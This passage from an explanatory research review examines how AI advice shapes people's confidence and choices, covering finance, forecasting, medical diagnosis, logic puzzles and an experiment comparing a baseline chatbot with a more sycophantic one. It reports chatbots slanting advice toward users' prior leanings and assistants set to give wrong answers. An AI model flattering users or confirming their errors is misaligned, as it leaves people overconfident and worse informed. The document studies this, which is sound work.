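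Croom inferred from the ratings that people were crediting themselves with the tool's ability, but did not measure this directly. Other research gives the idea mixed support. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 300 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip, and gave about half of them advice from ChatGPT on the second and third. They conclude that the advice raised people's confidence in their own planning, but average self-confidence after those events was the same with and without advice. People's final ratings depended less on their initial ones if they had received advice, so it seems to have made unsure people more confident and confident people less so.

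Everyone planned the fourth event alone. Before they started, people who had received advice earlier were no more confident than those who had not. If they had mistaken ChatGPT's ability for their own, they should have been more confident. However, they could not write their own prompts, so the advice was more like Croom's static text, which did not raise students' ratings either. The two studies are therefore compatible, but only Croom's supports the explanation that people credit themselves with the chatbot's ability.

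In an earlier study by Colombatto and colleagues, people could choose whether to get advice, and those who declined it tended to be more confident in themselves. The same tendency may have biased Croom's first experiment. Croom excluded 18 students for not using FinGPT, probably from the interactive group, since the static version required no action. If these students were also unusually confident, excluding them lowered the interactive group's average confidence, and the true effect may be larger than it appears.

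Working with a capable tool can also make people doubt themselves. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), a study of writing with AI, users' trust in the AI and belief in their own ability diverged. The researchers suggest that users kept seeing evidence of the system's skill but little of their own. But *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) found a pattern more like Croom's among 85 people doing learning tasks. Those who used a standard chatbot felt they understood the material well but learned less than people whose chatbot was designed to make them think, for example by giving hints.

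### How strong the evidence is

Croom tested the main predictions with one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. This halves the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The table gives p-values with and without this halving for self-rated ability to understand financial information, including results from a third experiment in which Croom varied how hard the questions were.

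| Comparison | Difference in self-rating | One-tailed p-value | Two-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, interactive and static | +0.47 | 0.036 | 0.07 |
| Experiment 1, interactive and no FinGPT | +0.58 | 0.022 | 0.04 |
| Experiment 2, more and less interactive | +0.53 | 0.052 | 0.10 |
| Experiment 3, interactive and static, harder questions | +0.45 | 0.099 | 0.20 |

Most of the results would not be significant without one-tailed tests, which are reasonable when a researcher has committed to a direction beforehand. The differences are also small, about a quarter of the typical spread between students in the first experiment. Still, three such similar differences between more and less interactive versions would be surprising if they were due to chance. Combining them gives a two-tailed p-value below 0.01.

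That calculation leaves out the people in the third experiment who had simpler questions. Among them, users of the interactive version rated their ability 0.52 points lower than users of the static one, though not significantly. Croom had expected a smaller effect with simpler questions than with harder ones, and the gap between the two effects was just significant (p = 0.049). But more than half of that gap comes from this drop, which the theory doesn't predict. Including these people raises the combined p-value above 0.1, so the evidence that interactivity makes people feel more able depends on treating harder questions as a separate case.

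### Willingness to invest

Only the third experiment involved investing. Croom recruited 389 people with stock market experience through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research studies. They assessed a fictional company, FitWear, using either the interactive or the static version of FinGPT. The simpler questions required only figures, such as FitWear's sales in North America, while the harder ones required interpretation, such as which regions contributed most to its performance and what this indicated. Croom expected people to credit themselves with more of the tool's ability on the harder questions, because the tool was doing more that they couldn't easily do alone.

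Participants then rated how attractive FitWear's shares were and how likely they would be to invest, and Croom averaged the two ratings. Participants next rated how comfortable they were with their ability to evaluate FitWear as an investment.

| Questions | FinGPT version | Willingness to invest (0 to 100) | Self-rated ability to evaluate FitWear (1 to 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder | Interactive | 75.5 | 8.48 |
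| Harder | Static | 72.9 | 7.89 |
| Simpler | Interactive | 73.3 | 7.84 |
| Simpler | Static | 70.8 | 8.09 |

With harder questions, people felt better able to evaluate FitWear after using the interactive version, a difference that would be significant even in a two-tailed test. With simpler questions, there was no significant difference. Croom predicted that willingness to invest would follow the same pattern, but it was about 2.5 points higher with the interactive version for both kinds of question. These two increases did not differ significantly (interaction p = 0.99), and the overall increase was not significant either (p = 0.13).

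Croom nevertheless concludes that interactivity increases willingness to invest, on the basis of a path analysis. This estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, here people's rating of their ability to evaluate FitWear. With harder questions, the interactive version raised that rating by 0.59 points. Croom's figures imply that people who rated themselves one point higher were also about 4.8 points more willing to invest. The estimated indirect effect is the product of the two:

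0.59 × 4.8 ≈ 2.8 points

The 90% confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 4.9, excluding zero. That is as lenient as a one-tailed test, and the more usual 95% interval would be wider. With simpler questions, the estimate was about −1.2 points, and its interval included zero.

### What the indirect path can show

The first number in that product is a difference between groups that Croom formed at random, so the interactive version probably caused it. The second is only a correlation, because nobody randomly assigned how able people felt. Someone who likes the look of FitWear may feel comfortable judging it and also want to buy its shares, without either feeling causing the other. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) shows how to estimate how much such unmeasured common causes could bias a path analysis.

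If people enjoyed chatting more than reading, the interactive version might have raised both ratings by improving their mood. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) points out that even a well-controlled randomised experiment can't rule out a common cause of this kind. Croom's results also suggest that something besides self-rated ability affected willingness to invest. With simpler questions, people who used the interactive version felt no more able to evaluate FitWear, but their willingness to invest rose by as much as it did with harder questions. Croom acknowledges that an unidentified influence may explain this.

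Participants also said how willing they were to invest before they rated their ability, so someone who had just said she would probably buy the shares might have rated her ability higher to be consistent. The analysis can't settle whether the willingness or the confidence came first. *That's a Lot to Process! Pitfalls of Popular Path Models*, a guide to these methods in *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*, explains that reversing the arrows in a model and comparing how well each version fits doesn't show which is right.

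The problem is common in Croom's field. *Losing Our Way* examines 193 path-analysis studies from five leading accounting journals, including the one that published Croom's article. Most claimed that path analysis strengthened their causal conclusions. It can check whether results are consistent with an explanation, but it is not a method for discovering causes. If people who felt more able had been no more willing to invest, that would have counted against Croom's explanation. They were more willing, but several other explanations would also predict this.

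Even a firmly established rise in willingness would not show that people were taking too much risk, because they invested no money and there was no correct level of willingness to compare theirs with. Brokerage records are better evidence on whether people take too much risk.

The experiments also don't test agreement, because FinGPT only answered factual questions and participants did not tell it what they thought of the shares. To test agreement, researchers would first have to ask participants whether they would buy FitWear. FinGPT could then endorse their answer, challenge it or take no position, while giving everyone the same facts. Using both the chat and the static page would show whether endorsement has more effect in a conversation. Participants would also need to analyse another company without help, to check their self-ratings, and then invest real money.

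### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), about 300 managers and executives looked at a recent price chart for Nvidia, whose chips power many AI systems, and privately forecast what its share price would be in a month. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the shares in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to each other. Afterwards, everyone made a second forecast.

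In *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, Çelebi (2025) reports that people who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to each other lowered theirs by $2.20. The ChatGPT group also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence, while the discussion group became less likely to do so. A month later, the ChatGPT group's second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the discussion group's proved more accurate.

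ChatGPT appeared to make executives more confident and less accurate, but decimals in a forecast are a weak measure of confidence. A forecast of $142.37 looks more certain than one of $140 and may reflect overprecision, but the executive may also have copied a price that ChatGPT gave with decimals. Asking executives for 90% ranges would have been a better test.

Which group's forecasts were more accurate depends on what one share did in one month. Suppose both groups' first forecasts averaged $130. After the changes that Çelebi reports, the ChatGPT group's average would be about $135 and the discussion group's about $128. If the price ended at $120, the discussion group would be off by about $8 and the ChatGPT group by about $15. If it ended at $140, the discussion group would be off by about $12 and the ChatGPT group by about $5. All the forecasts were judged against the same price, so recruiting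 more executives would not have solved this problem. The experiment shows that ChatGPT made the executives' forecasts more optimistic, but not that it would make forecasts less accurate for other shares or in other months.

The comparison with discussion is also hard to interpret. The discussion group may have done well simply because talking to colleagues helps, as it did in Minson and colleagues' work on numerical estimates. The study had no group that reconsidered their forecasts alone, which would have shown how much forecasts change without advice. Because members of a group influence each other, their forecasts also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

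The researchers suggest that ChatGPT may have extrapolated from Nvidia's past rise, and that its detailed, confident answers may have impressed the executives. They also suggest that people in the discussions may have held back from extreme forecasts to avoid looking naive. The experiment did not test these explanations separately. The version of ChatGPT used had no current market data, so one that could search the web might have given different answers.

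Agreement probably isn't the whole explanation. The procedure Çelebi describes did not require executives to tell ChatGPT their first forecast. Even if they did, a chatbot that only agreed with it would have given them no reason to change it, but they raised it by $5 on average. ChatGPT might have encouraged a general optimism they already felt, or its answers might have been optimistic whatever they thought.

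An experiment could test whether a chatbot is optimistic or tends to agree with the user by including shares that people expect to fall. An optimistic chatbot should raise forecasts for those shares too, whereas one that agrees with the user should support the lower forecasts. Researchers would need to record each person's first forecast, then randomly assign the chatbot to endorse it, challenge it or judge the shares without seeing it. They would also need many shares over several months, and a group that revised its forecasts without advice. If participants then invested their own money, the experiment could show whether endorsement led them to take bigger positions.

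## Diagnoses and reasoning tests where the AI may be wrong

The executives who forecast Nvidia's share price were all judged against a single outcome. Researchers can learn more from tasks that have many questions with known answers, such as reading medical images or solving logic puzzles, because they can compare confidence with accuracy on each question and see what happens when the AI is wrong.

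### The four cases

When a person answers a two-choice question and then sees the AI's answer, she may be right or wrong, and the AI may agree or disagree, which gives four cases. The table shows the error each case can lead to, using terms from Rosenbacke's (2025) thesis on doctors and AI. It also shows how often each case occurs in 100 questions with the independent and echoing advisors from the earlier worked example.

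| First answer | AI's response | Possible error | Independent advisor | Echoing advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Agrees | None, if she keeps her answer | 48 | 57 |
| Right | Disagrees | She switches to the AI's wrong answer (false conflict) | 12 | 3 |
| Wrong | Agrees | She keeps her wrong answer and feels surer of it (false confirmation) | 8 | 32 |
| Wrong | Disagrees | She keeps her wrong answer despite a correct warning (true conflict) | 32 | 8 |

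False confirmation occurs when an advisor agrees with a person's wrong answer, making her confident in it and giving her a reason to stop checking. This happens four times as often with the echoing advisor as with the independent one.

False conflict can also leave someone confident and wrong, but in the AI's answer instead of their own. Adopting the AI's answer is deference, while keeping one's own answer and becoming surer of it is confirmation. Researchers easily confuse the two because both can raise confidence, but they call for different remedies. A more accurate AI makes deference safer, but it does little to make confirmation safer if it mostly echoes the user.

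### Professionals who judged first

In an early study, *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024), mental health professionals and psychology students read patient descriptions with assessments and triage recommendations from a mock AI. They trusted and accepted the recommendations more when these matched their own initial diagnoses. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical when the AI disagreed with them. These findings concern trust in the AI rather than confidence in the diagnosis. Some of this preference for agreement may also be reasonable, since a competent psychologist has grounds to doubt an AI that contradicts her.

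*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment by Rosenbacke in which doctors assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of the doctors revised a wrong diagnosis after the AI confirmed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors. But the doctors might have kept most of those diagnoses without any advice, so the AI did not necessarily cause the errors.

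Rosbach and colleagues also measured confidence. They asked 28 people who work with pathology samples, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images and rate their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task on the same images with estimates from a real AI model, which was very accurate on about half of the images.

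The researchers then looked at cases where a participant's first estimate was off by more than five percentage points. Confidence in the second estimate averaged 3.87 when the AI had made a similar error and 3.24 when its estimate was more than 15 points from the participant's. False confirmation would produce this pattern, but the researchers did not test whether the difference was significant. They also didn't control when the AI agreed. People and AI may agree more on clearer images, which would also make people more confident. The comparison also can't show whether agreement raised confidence or disagreement lowered it.

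Rosbach and colleagues also report that when a participant's first estimate was further from the AI's, the final estimate was too, by an average of 0.61 points for each extra point of initial distance. As they acknowledge, this alone is not evidence of confirmation bias. Someone who always moved 39% of the way toward the AI would produce the same figure. In a further analysis, participants gave the AI's estimate more weight when it was close to their own.

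### Eardrums and mammograms

A larger study found that wrong advice made doctors less accurate but not less confident. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 259 Swedish doctors and medical students 21 images of eardrums. Participants chose among three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. They then saw the images again with diagnoses that the researchers had written but attributed to an AI. Eighteen of these diagnoses were right and three were wrong.

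| Images | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Confidence alone | Confidence with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (18) | 67% | 83% | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| AI wrong (3) | 41% | 25% | 3.2 | 3.2 |

For the three images the AI misdiagnosed, participants had made 322 correct diagnoses on their own, and they abandoned 174 of them (54%) after seeing the AI's. They had also made 455 wrong diagnoses, of which 411 were still wrong afterward. There were three possible diagnoses, so a participant and the AI could both be wrong without agreeing. Some of the 411 were probably false confirmations, while in other cases the AI gave a different wrong diagnosis. Average confidence could therefore have stayed steady because it rose among people the AI agreed with and fell among the rest.

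Hedman and colleagues found that the most experienced doctors' accuracy on the three images fell from 56% to 36%, at least as large a drop as in any other group. They conclude that the wrong suggestions did not mislead these doctors, but the drop suggests otherwise.

The study also had no group that saw the images twice without AI. This matters because people evidently change some answers on a second look for reasons other than the AI's disagreement. In another study of ear disease, *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians corrected 384 errors across 1,300 assessments after seeing the AI's diagnosis. They also abandoned 46 correct diagnoses, including 33 that the AI had agreed with.

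Other medical studies had mixed results on confidence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents classified mammograms by how suspicious they looked, then reassessed them with AI. Their average confidence rose from 3.95 to 4.16. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) found that clinicians' confidence barely changed whether the AI was right or wrong. Wrong AI advice did not reduce their accuracy, which was 25% with or without it. A review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that wrong advice often made people less accurate. It also cites two studies in which wrong advice lowered people's confidence and one in which it did not. Some professionals therefore seem to sense that something is wrong, even if they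 don't always find the right answer.

### Puzzles with an unreliable assistant

Most people who consult a chatbot have less training than these doctors. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments, with a pooled analysis of 1,372 people. Participants attempted seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

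Participants could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, with 359 people, one group had no assistant. In the other two experiments, everyone had the assistant for all but one randomly placed puzzle, which served as the no-AI comparison.

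| Experiment and condition | Correct without AI | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, with incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

These figures include puzzles where people had an assistant but didn't use it. In the first experiment, participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong.

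Access to the assistant raised both confidence and accuracy. Accuracy rose because the assistant's right answers helped more than its wrong answers hurt. The next table compares confidence with accuracy, treating confidence ratings from 0 to 100 as percentages. The accuracy figures with AI assume that the assistant was right on half of the puzzles.

| Experiment | AI available | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration gap |
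|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | 45.8% | 65.3% | 19.5 points |
| First | Yes | About 51% | 77.0% | About 26 points |
| Third, both conditions | No | 52.7% | 77.5% | 24.8 points |
| Third, both conditions | Yes | About 56% | 82.2% | About 26 points |

In the first experiment, confidence rose by about 12 points, but the calibration gap rose by only about 6. In the third, the gap rose by little more than 1. On average, the assistant therefore increased overconfidence much less than it increased confidence.

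In the third experiment, people were much more overconfident on puzzles the assistant got wrong than on those it got right. They rated their confidence after each puzzle, and the ratings averaged about 82%, with no significant difference between the two kinds of puzzle. Their accuracy was 74% when the assistant was right and 38% when it was wrong, so their confidence exceeded their accuracy by roughly 8 points on the first kind and 44 on the second.

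### Incentives, feedback and time pressure

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. When the assistant was wrong, those who consulted it rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% among people without incentives or feedback. Shaw and Nave introduced the incentives and feedback together, so it is unclear which mattered more.

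People with incentives and feedback still solved 19 percentage points fewer puzzles when the assistant was wrong than when they had no assistant. For the others, the difference was 12 points. Incentives and feedback improved people's performance overall, but there was no sign that they reduced the harm from wrong answers. Confidence did not change significantly either.

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes another experiment with wrong AI advice, in which paying people helped only a little. Accuracy rose from 9% to 16%, and the share who admitted they didn't know rose from 3% to 8%. Among people without AI, accuracy was 27%, and 44% admitted they didn't know.

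In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate whether or not they had an assistant. It did not significantly change how selectively they followed right and wrong advice. In the pooled data, however, among people who consulted an assistant that was wrong, the limit reduced the share who rejected its answer and found the right one by about 12 percentage points, to 6%. This was mostly because more people rejected the wrong answer but still failed to solve the puzzle.

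In Rosbach and colleagues' study, pathology staff gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure, when they had ten seconds per image (0.55 instead of 0.49, where 1 means adopting it completely). Their confidence was almost the same, at 3.63 and 3.65.

### Law-school test questions

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) used a chatbot without planted errors. They asked 246 Americans to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test, consulting ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once on each. Participants got 13.0 right on average, compared with 9.5 in an earlier sample of 3,543 people who worked without AI. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7.

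Participants thought they had got 16.5 problems right, 3.5 more than they had. Their confidence averaged 82% on problems they got right and 77% on those they got wrong, so it did little to help them spot mistakes. Combining these figures gives an average confidence of about 81%. Their accuracy was 65%, so the calibration gap was about 16 points.

Much of this optimism preceded the test, since participants predicted a score of 16.0 with ChatGPT before they saw the problems. They also overrated ChatGPT, estimating afterwards that it would have scored 17.7 alone, so their high estimates of their own scores may largely reflect too much faith in its answers. They put their unaided score at 11.6 both before and after the test, so there was no sign that they credited themselves with ChatGPT's ability, the effect Croom's explanation would predict.

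People also overestimate their scores without AI, as the earlier sample did, though Fernandes and colleagues estimated, using a statistical model, that the bias was about half as large. For a proper comparison, a second experiment had 452 people work either with or without AI and offered a bonus for estimating their score correctly (Dolan, 2025, *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*). The AI users again scored higher and still overestimated their scores.

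Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* quotes one of the researchers as saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", but the evidence in the first experiment is weaker than this suggests. People who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores somewhat more, but the correlation was only 0.21, so reported understanding accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The other two parts of the literacy questionnaire, on judging AI critically and using it in practice, were not significantly related to overestimation. People also rated their own literacy, and those who overrate their knowledge of AI may overrate their test scores for the same reason.

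AI users don't overestimate themselves in every setting. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their score on a final test, and all five groups underestimated it on average. Those who had used AI without added feedback or rewards guessed 0.53 points too low, and those who had not used AI guessed 0.93 points too low, but the differences among the five groups were not significant.

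### Deference or confirmation

Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as following the assistant with little scrutiny, and they count every adoption of its wrong answer as surrender. But they did not record what people thought before consulting it. The assistant's wrong answer was also the tempting one, which many participants would have reached on their own. Some of those counted may therefore have already made the mistake before the assistant confirmed it.

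The first experiment allows a rough estimate of how many people would have been wrong anyway. When the assistant was wrong, people consulted it on 53% of puzzles and followed it on 80% of those, so they adopted its wrong answer on about 42 puzzles in every 100. Yet they solved only 14 fewer puzzles per 100 than people without an assistant. This suggests that they would have failed about two-thirds of those 42 puzzles without the assistant too. Some people had probably thought of the same answer before consulting it, while others may have copied it without thinking.

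Fernandes and colleagues' experiments can't separate deference from confirmation either, because participants could consult ChatGPT before answering. Asked how they had used it, 59% said they relied on it heavily, often by copying in the question and accepting the answer. Another 22% said they used it to check answers they had worked out themselves. Deference was probably more common, but ChatGPT could have confirmed the second group's answers.

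Researchers need to record people's first answers and their confidence in them to separate deference from confirmation. Hedman and colleagues did this, and found that participants abandoned 174 correct diagnoses when the AI was wrong. This is the clearest sign of deference among these studies, although participants may have changed some of those diagnoses because they looked again. The study did not report how confidence changed in each of the four cases. The mammogram study is more informative about confidence. In at least 268 of its 2,230 readings, residents kept their original classification but became more confident in it. Confirmation is a more likely explanation than deference because they had not replaced their answer with the AI's, although looking again could have had the same effect.

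Rosbach and colleagues could identify cases in which the AI shared a person's error, but they did not control when it agreed. *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on self-diagnosis by people without medical training, includes a condition in which the AI always confirms the user's first diagnosis, right or wrong. A user who follows the AI therefore keeps the same answer.

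## Thirty decisions made with and without a chatbot

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* provides the strongest evidence that agreeable chatbots don't push people further toward what they already favour. John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, of Carnegie Mellon University, recorded which way people were leaning on a wide range of decisions, then had them decide with or without a chatbot. An ordinary chatbot agreed with people but still moved them away from their leanings and made their answers more accurate. It also made them more confident, and a more sycophantic version made them surer that their leanings had been right.

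### Ten decisions each

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 Americans online and gave each of them ten tasks, drawn at random from thirty. People decided, for instance, how much of $3 to share with a stranger, how to split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, and how much they would pay for two bags of coffee. Seven of the thirty tasks, such as working out a tax bill, had a correct answer, and in 24, people's choices could affect their pay.

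Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2025) had used the tasks in *Behavioral Attenuation* to study how strongly people respond to changes in things like wages and prices. By reusing this set, Conlon and Schwardmann avoided choosing tasks that would favour a particular result.

After reading about a task, people clicked one of two buttons to show their initial leaning, such as keeping more in savings or investing more in the fund. Each decision was then randomly assigned to one of three conditions. In the no-AI control, people went straight to their final choice. In the other two, they first talked to either a baseline chatbot, which imitated products like ChatGPT, or a more sycophantic one. The second had the same instructions plus a line telling it to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Everyone went through all three conditions over the ten tasks. About half the chats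 used GPT-4o and half used GPT-5.2.

Each chat started with a prepared message that described the task and stated the person's leaning. People could edit it, but 86% of the time they sent it unchanged, so they usually told the chatbot which choice they favoured. Chats lasted between two and a half and four minutes.

To check whether the chatbots were sycophantic, the researchers listed 201 considerations for and against the options. Another AI model marked which of them came up in each of about 10,000 chats. It agreed with human raters on 79% of these judgments, while the human raters agreed with each other on 73%. On average, 62% of the considerations the baseline chatbot raised supported the person's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one.

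The baseline chatbot therefore favoured the user's side but also raised points against it. For example, one participant was leaning toward keeping most of the $1,000 in savings. The chatbot praised the peace of mind this would bring and suggested putting about 20% in the fund, but added that funds have usually done better than savings over longer periods. The participant invested $200.

### The gap between people leaning opposite ways

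If a chatbot only reinforced people's leanings, those leaning toward a large investment would invest more after a chat and those leaning toward a small one would invest less. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore measured the gap between the average choices of people who leaned "up" and people who leaned "down", and tested whether a chat widened or narrowed it. To combine thirty different tasks, they expressed every choice in standard deviations, using the spread of choices in the control group for that task. They then estimated this equation:

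Choice = α + β₀ × LeanUp + β₁ × Chat × LeanUp + β₂ × Chat × LeanDown + error

LeanUp, LeanDown and Chat each equal 1 when true and 0 otherwise. Without a chat, people leaning down choose α on average and people leaning up choose α + β₀, so β₀ is the gap between them. A chat changes the choices of people leaning up by β₁ and those of people leaning down by β₂, so the gap changes by β₁ − β₂.

Without a chat, the choices of people leaning up and people leaning down differed by 1.03 standard deviations. The baseline chatbot lowered the first group's choices by 0.11 and raised the second group's by 0.10, which narrowed the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. If the standard deviation in the savings task were $250, people leaning toward the fund would invest $257 more than the others without a chat and $203 more after one.

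With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.03 narrower than in the control group, which could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two chatbots was highly significant. Sycophancy therefore pushed people toward their leanings, but only enough to cancel the narrowing that the baseline chatbot produced.

The baseline chatbot's effect was also consistent. The gap narrowed in 25 of the thirty tasks, and the narrowing was significant in ten of them by a lenient standard (p < 0.10). The gap widened significantly by that standard only in the coffee task, and chance alone would produce one or two such results among thirty tasks. The effect did not differ significantly between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer.

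The size of the effect is less certain. Three tasks offered only two options, so anyone who changed their mind had to switch to the other one, and even random switches would narrow the gap. When the researchers replaced the choices in these tasks with how certain people were that one option was right, the overall narrowing fell from 0.22 to 0.14 but remained significant.

Some of the narrowing may also come from having time to think. People who chatted spent about three minutes on the problem before choosing, while the control group chose straight away. Narrowing was no greater after longer chats, but the chats differed little in length, and people who kept talking may have differed from those who stopped. Time to think can't explain the difference between the two chatbots, because chats with each lasted equally long. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence about the effect of added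 sycophancy than about how much the baseline chatbot's information helped.

### What other researchers had expected

Conlon and Schwardmann also described the tasks to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, told them the chatbot would resemble ChatGPT, and asked them to predict the result. About 85% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic. When asked how a sycophantic chatbot would affect the gap, 82% predicted that the gap would widen, and only 10% predicted that it would narrow by at least as much as it did.

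Most of the experts who predicted a narrower gap expected sycophancy to backfire because obvious flattery would make people reconsider. They were wrong about that too, since the gap narrowed less when the chatbot was more sycophantic. Only six of the 249 predicted both that a sycophantic chatbot would narrow the gap and that more sycophancy would narrow it less.

The survey makes it harder to dismiss the result on the grounds that nobody would have expected sycophancy to matter in these tasks. However, the experts predicted people's choices, not whether people would become overconfident.

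### More confident, and sometimes more accurate

After each decision, people rated how certain they were that their best choice was close to the one they had made. When sharing $3, for example, they rated how certain they were that the best amount was within ten cents of their choice. Enke and colleagues call the remaining doubt cognitive uncertainty. In most tasks, people also rated how certain they were that the right answer was on their side of a fixed threshold, such as above $1.50. The researchers used these ratings to compare how certain people leaning up and people leaning down were that the right answer was above the threshold.

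The table compares both chatbots with the no-AI control. All the figures are in standard deviations.

| Measure | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between choices | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Size of errors, tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Certainty about the final choice, tasks with a correct answer | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| Certainty about the final choice, other tasks | +0.13 | +0.20 |
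| Gap in confidence about which side was right | −0.07 | +0.12 |

Both chatbots made people more certain of their final choices. People's errors also became smaller with the baseline chatbot, so their added certainty may have been justified. The improvement in accuracy with the more sycophantic chatbot is doubtful. It fell to 0.04 and was no longer significant when the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and between tasks, while the increases in certainty barely changed. The baseline chatbot's improvement stayed at 0.12, but the difference in accuracy between the two chatbots was not quite significant (p = 0.09).

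The last row of the table is the clearest sign of overconfidence. People who talked to the more sycophantic chatbot made choices no more extreme than the control group's, but they were surer that the right answer lay on the side they had first favoured. As the earlier worked example showed, correct reasoning doesn't produce such an increase on average. If people were well calibrated without a chat, they gave the chatbot's support too much weight, though some of the increase may have been justified if they were underconfident.

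The increase probably didn't come from people putting their views into words, because they did that with the baseline chatbot too and didn't become surer of their side. The gap in confidence shrank slightly after those chats, but the change was no longer significant after the same adjustments.

### Why a narrower gap doesn't rule out overconfidence

Subtracting one figure in the table from another doesn't give a calibration gap, because the rise of 0.16 standard deviations in certainty and the fall of 0.12 in the size of errors are measured on different scales. The researchers could calculate that gap for the seven tasks with a correct answer, but the paper reports only the changes in certainty and error.

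An invented example, based on one of the seven tasks, shows how the gap between forecasts could narrow and errors shrink while overconfidence grows. A company earned $75,000 last year, and the task's rules imply that it will earn $84,000 this year. Suppose that without a chat, people leaning toward a high forecast say $94,000 and people leaning toward a low one say $78,000. After a chat, they say $92,000 and $80,000. The gap has narrowed from $16,000 to $12,000, and everyone is $2,000 closer to the truth, but still nobody is within $3,000 of it. If people's average certainty that they are within $3,000 rises from 50% to 55%, the calibration gap grows from 50 points to 55.

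Conlon and Schwardmann take the rise in certainty as a sign that people found the baseline chatbot informative. That is reasonable for the tasks where accuracy improved, but confidence can also rise when advice makes people less accurate. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), a study of wrong AI advice, access to the advice nearly doubled people's confidence when no money was at stake, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. So in the 23 tasks without a correct answer, greater certainty doesn't show that people made better decisions.

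### Users who expect a chatbot to agree

Conlon and Schwardmann offer a model of how choices could converge even though a chatbot slants its advice toward whatever the user favours. In the model, users know roughly how much chatbots do this and correct for it.

Suppose one user expects a share price to rise 10% over the next year and another expects it to fall 10%. The chatbot's own estimate is a rise of 2%, but it shifts its answer 6 points toward each user's view, so it tells the first user to expect a rise of 8% and the second to expect a fall of 4%. If both users know about the shift, they can undo it and recover the 2% estimate. If they then give that estimate and their own view equal weight, the first expects a rise of 6% and the second a fall of 4%, which halves the gap between them from 20 points to 10.

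If neither user knows about the shift, they average their own views with what the chatbot told them and end up at +9% and −7%. The gap is then 16 points, which is wider than it would be if they had corrected for the shift but still narrower than where they started. In general, the gap changes by

w × [2(β − b) − D]

where w is the weight users give the advice, β is how far the chatbot shifts its answer, b is how far users expect it to, and D is the original gap. With equal weights and no suspicion, this is 0.5 × [2(6 − 0) − 20] = −4. The gap would widen only if the chatbot shifted its answers by over 10 points more than users expected.

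The gap in the experiment could therefore have narrowed even if people took the advice at face value, so the narrowing doesn't show that they corrected for sycophancy. In the model, a user's certainty depends on how reliable she thinks the advice is, not on which way it points. The trusting users in the example would be just as sure as those who made the correction, although the trusting users' estimates would be 3 points closer to their original views.

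There is some evidence that people correct for sycophancy. The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 among people who used AI at least weekly and by 0.10 among the rest, a significant difference. Frequent users may know better what to expect. But they also found the chats more useful, so the gap may have narrowed because they gave the advice more weight. Rathje and colleagues' participants saw chatbots that validated them as unbiased, which suggests that many people wouldn't think to correct for the agreement.

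In chats with the baseline chatbot, the gap was narrower when the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing considerations or mentioned more facts that could be checked. Among the aspects of sycophancy the researchers compared, the share of supporting considerations predicted people's choices best and flattery predicted them least. These are correlations, because people's own messages influenced what the chatbot said.

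### Whether users want more agreement

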